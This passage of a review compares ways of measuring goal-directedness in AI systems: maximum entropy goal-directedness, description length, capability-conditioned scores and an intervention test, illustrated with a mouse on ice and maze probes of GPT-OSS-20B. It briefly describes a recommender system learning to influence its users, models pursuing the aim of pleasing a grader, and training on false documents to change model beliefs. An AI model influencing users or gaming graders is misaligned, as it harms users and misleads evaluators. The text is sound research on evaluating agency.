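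The researchers also excluded runs that a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. This happened occasionally with the smaller models. If some of those models had in effect given up, excluding those runs would make them look more goal-directed.

A model with a low GD may still have a goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. Under the free energy functional, such a model would be balancing the height of the tower against the cost of information. Stopping early can then be the best choice for an agent that wants a tall tower, but under GD it counts as a failure to pursue the goal fully.

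### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks water very well, but it fails this test because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but slips to the opposite side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that wants cheese and learns of the change should switch to left.

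The method distinguishes what happens in one round, such as where the mouse ends up, from the rules behind it. The rules are the chance of slipping, the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mouse's policy. The experimenter changes one rule while holding the others fixed, gives the mouse many rounds to learn, and records whether its policy changes.

A further experiment distinguishes ends from means, which MEG often cannot do. The experimenter makes the cheese arrive at random, regardless of where the mouse is. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

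Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every agent's decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change. Real agents don't, but the basic test can still work for a limited agent if the experimenter collects enough data. In the free energy model, a mouse with β = 1, a uniform default and a utility of 1 for cheese would go right 60% of the time before the change in the ice and 40% afterwards. The test fails if the mouse cannot learn about the change at all.

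This way of thinking can expose influence that a designer has missed. Earlier work had proposed training a recommendation system on the clicks predicted by a model of its users, so that it would have no incentive to change their opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers build the user model from past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations will change the predictions, and therefore what the system learns to recommend. The system would then adapt to the ways it can influence people.

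In practice, someone has to decide which variables to include and what counts as a rule. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) write in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". In *discovering agents*, a forum discussion of the paper, Roman Leventov objects that people can change their policy after a single event, so a policy is not always a fixed rule that changes only between experiments. Another reader asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the researchers replies that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, and distinguishes it from "proper agents", which can adapt without anything redesigning them. The same researcher thinks the method is mainly useful for clarifying concepts, because an experiment that is possible in principle can settle what a claim means even if nobody runs it.

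### Looking inside a model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues varied the task and also searched for the model's beliefs. Across 300 grids, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell as the grids got larger, the walls denser and, usually, the goal farther away. This pattern fits a limited agent trying to reach the goal, but it also fits any system that processes complicated inputs less accurately.

Changes that leave the difficulty the same, such as reflecting the grid, had no significant effect, with p-values for success rate and accuracy between 0.18 and 0.95. However, the test compared averages. If the starts and goals are placed at random, a model that is better at moving right than left will do better on some reflected grids and worse on others, so its average will stay about the same. The result is therefore stronger evidence against an overall effect of the changes than against a preference for one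 direction.

The model went to a useless key in 17% of runs, which is stronger evidence of a competing influence. Some of these visits probably didn't lengthen its route, since 97.2% of its moves on those grids were optimal. But three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key, compared with about half expected from random moves. On grids with two equally short routes and the key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model with no preference between the routes would do so in 50%.

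The small network that decoded the model's map of each grid, called a *probe*, received the model's internal activity and the coordinates of a square. On 11×11 grids, it correctly identified what was in the square 75.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. The map was blurry and missed many walls, but the probe's best guesses for the model's position and the goal were on average less than two squares off.

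The next table compares the model's moves with the best moves on the real grid and on the decoded map:

| Wall density | Moves that are right on the real grid | Moves that are right on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that are right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | – |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
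| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On grids with few walls, the decoded map accounts for most of the model's mistakes. On the densest grids, it accounts for 37.4%, not much more than the 25% expected if the map's move were chosen at random from the four available. The model makes the most mistakes on these dense grids, so false beliefs about the map leave many of its errors unexplained.

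At almost every density, the model's moves also fit the real grid better than the decoded map. If the map accurately recorded what the model believed, the moves should fit the map better. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the problem is having to choose only one square for the goal and one for the model. When they allowed up to ten candidates for each, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But each extra candidate also makes a wrong move more likely to count as right.

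A second kind of decoder predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. Before the model reasoned, it got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. However, routes often contain straight runs, and a decoder that had learned only this would also beat random guessing. Larger decoders were not consistently better, which is some evidence that the decoder was reading a plan from the model rather than solving the maze itself.

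Reasoning seems to change what the model represents. After the model reasoned, the next move was easier to decode but the map was harder to decode, with the probe's accuracy on the map falling from about 75% to 60%.

None of this shows that the model uses the decoded information to choose its moves. The prompt contains the whole grid as text, so the model's activity would contain some information about the grid even if the model ignored the goal. To test whether the information affects the moves, Arghal and colleagues changed the position of the start or the goal, recorded the model's activity on the altered grid, and copied it into a run on the original grid. They also copied activity from the original into a run on the altered grid. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change the move, but only when the copied activity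 came from the part of the prompt that contains the grid or from just before the answer. That is close to giving the model a different grid or a different answer, so it does not show where the decision happens.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* points out that looking for goals inside a model assumes that goals correspond to distinct internal states. These probes decode squares and moves, which the model would need in order to reach the goal square whether its goal was to get there for its own sake, to follow the instructions or to please a grader.

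### Five cases

The table applies MEG, description length, capability conditioning (GD) and the intervention test to five systems. Verdicts marked "reasoned" follow from the definition or an informal argument, and nobody measured them in the studies described here.

| System | MEG | Description length | Capability conditioning | Intervention test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Maximum (reasoned) | Borderline (reasoned) | 1 (reasoned) | Not an agent without its designers (reasoned) |
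| Random policy | 0 (proved) | 92% likely to be a device (measured) | 0, or undefined if it can do no better (reasoned) | Not an agent (reasoned) |
| Willing but incompetent agent | Low (reasoned) | Agent, if it does well enough (measured for one inefficient route) | 1 (reasoned) | Agent, if it can learn about the change (reasoned) |
| Lookup table copied from an expert | Same as the expert (reasoned) | Same as the expert (reasoned) | Depends on what the table covers (reasoned) | Not an agent, unless the table covers the change (reasoned) |
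| Language model following an instruction | About 0.38 nats per move in dense mazes (estimated from measured accuracy) | Undecided | Below 1 for most models tested (measured) | Adapts when a key becomes useless (measured), but the verdict depends on what counts as its policy (reasoned) |
| **What the observer needs in advance** | Variables, possible goals and a way to run other policies | Possible goals, a programming language and a penalty for computation | A goal, a way to score it and reliable tests of each skill | Variables, and a way to change each rule and let the system learn about it |

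If a thermostat always makes the better choice between switching the heater on and off, its MEG is 0.69 nats per decision, which is the maximum. MEG compares the goal only with random guessing. Orseau and colleagues compare it with a simple heating rule, and they call the case borderline because the rule is about as short a description as the goal. The thermostat's GD is 1 because switching the heater is its only ability and it always uses that ability.

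Kenton and colleagues reach a different verdict by imagining a heater that cools the room. The thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was too cold, but its designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known about the heater, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. MEG would not reveal the problem even if the observer measured it after the change, because a system that always makes the worst choice also gets the maximum score. The signed version that MacDermott and colleagues suggest would fall from 0.69 to −0.69.

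No method attributes a goal to a random policy, but GD can be undefined for one. If an expert moves at random out of boredom, GD is correctly 0. If a system also acts at random in the skill tests, its full-effort score equals its random score, and the formula divides zero by zero. An evaluator therefore has to establish that a system can do better than chance before calling it unmotivated.

MEG and GD can give very different scores to an agent that pursues a goal with little skill. Suppose an agent tries to pick the best of four moves but succeeds only 40% of the time, and its mistakes are random. Its MEG is 0.05 nats per move, out of a possible 1.39, while its GD is 1 if 40% is the best it can do. The scores differ because MEG measures how much evidence each move provides, while GD measures effort. Over 100 moves, the evidence adds up to odds of more than 200 to 1 in favour of the goal over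 random guessing.

MEG and capability conditioning conflict over agents that make systematic mistakes, such as a wasp that flies into sugar traps. Under MEG, this behaviour counts as evidence that the wasp wants to be in the trap. Capability conditioning requires first testing whether the wasp can recognise traps. If it cannot, flying into one is no evidence against the idea that it wants only the sugar.

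A table that lists a chess expert's move in every position behaves just as the expert does, so methods based only on that behaviour must treat the two alike. The intervention test separates them by changing the game, for example so that the player who is checkmated wins. An expert who hears about the new rule will play differently, but the table will keep giving the old moves. The table fails the test because it is incomplete, and an impossibly large table that also listed the expert's response to every announcement of a new rule would pass.

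The table's GD depends on whether it contains answers to the tests of separate skills. If it doesn't, its predicted score will be low but its actual play will be excellent, giving a GD above 1. Everitt and colleagues interpret a GD above 1 as a sign that the evaluator has misjudged the system's abilities, which would be correct here.

The language model GPT-OSS-20B gets a positive MEG for reaching the goal square because it does much better than chance. The description-length test has no result yet, since nobody has compared the goal with the shortest list of habits that predicts the model's moves equally well. A GD below 1 does not contradict the positive MEG, because the GD scores come from other models on other tasks and because a model can clearly pursue a goal without using all its ability.

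The intervention test is the hardest to apply. Without retraining, GPT-OSS-20B collected the key much less often when there was no door to unlock. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy is generally not an agent, because its fixed weights cannot adapt to a change in what its actions do. A language model is an awkward exception, because it can read about such a change in its prompt. The model adapted its policy if the door counts as a rule of the world, but if the door counts as part of the input, the model followed one fixed policy that responds differently to different grids.

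A cleaner experiment would keep the grid the same and tell the model that "up" now moves it down. This would show whether the model chooses moves for their effects or for their names, though it still wouldn't settle whether reading an instruction counts as adapting. Højmark and colleagues' experiment with false documents is similar, since it changed what models believed about the effects of their coding style. It did so through further training, so on Kenton and colleagues' account the agent might be the model together with its training.

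The methods also differ in whether they could find a goal that nobody suspected. GD requires the evaluator to name the goal, so a low score may show that something competes with the instructions but not what that something is. MEG and description length can search a set of possible goals. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can identify which of the experiment's variables a system values, but it can pick the wrong one if the right one is missing. For example, if the experimenter omits the cheese from the variables, the procedure identifies position as what the mouse values.
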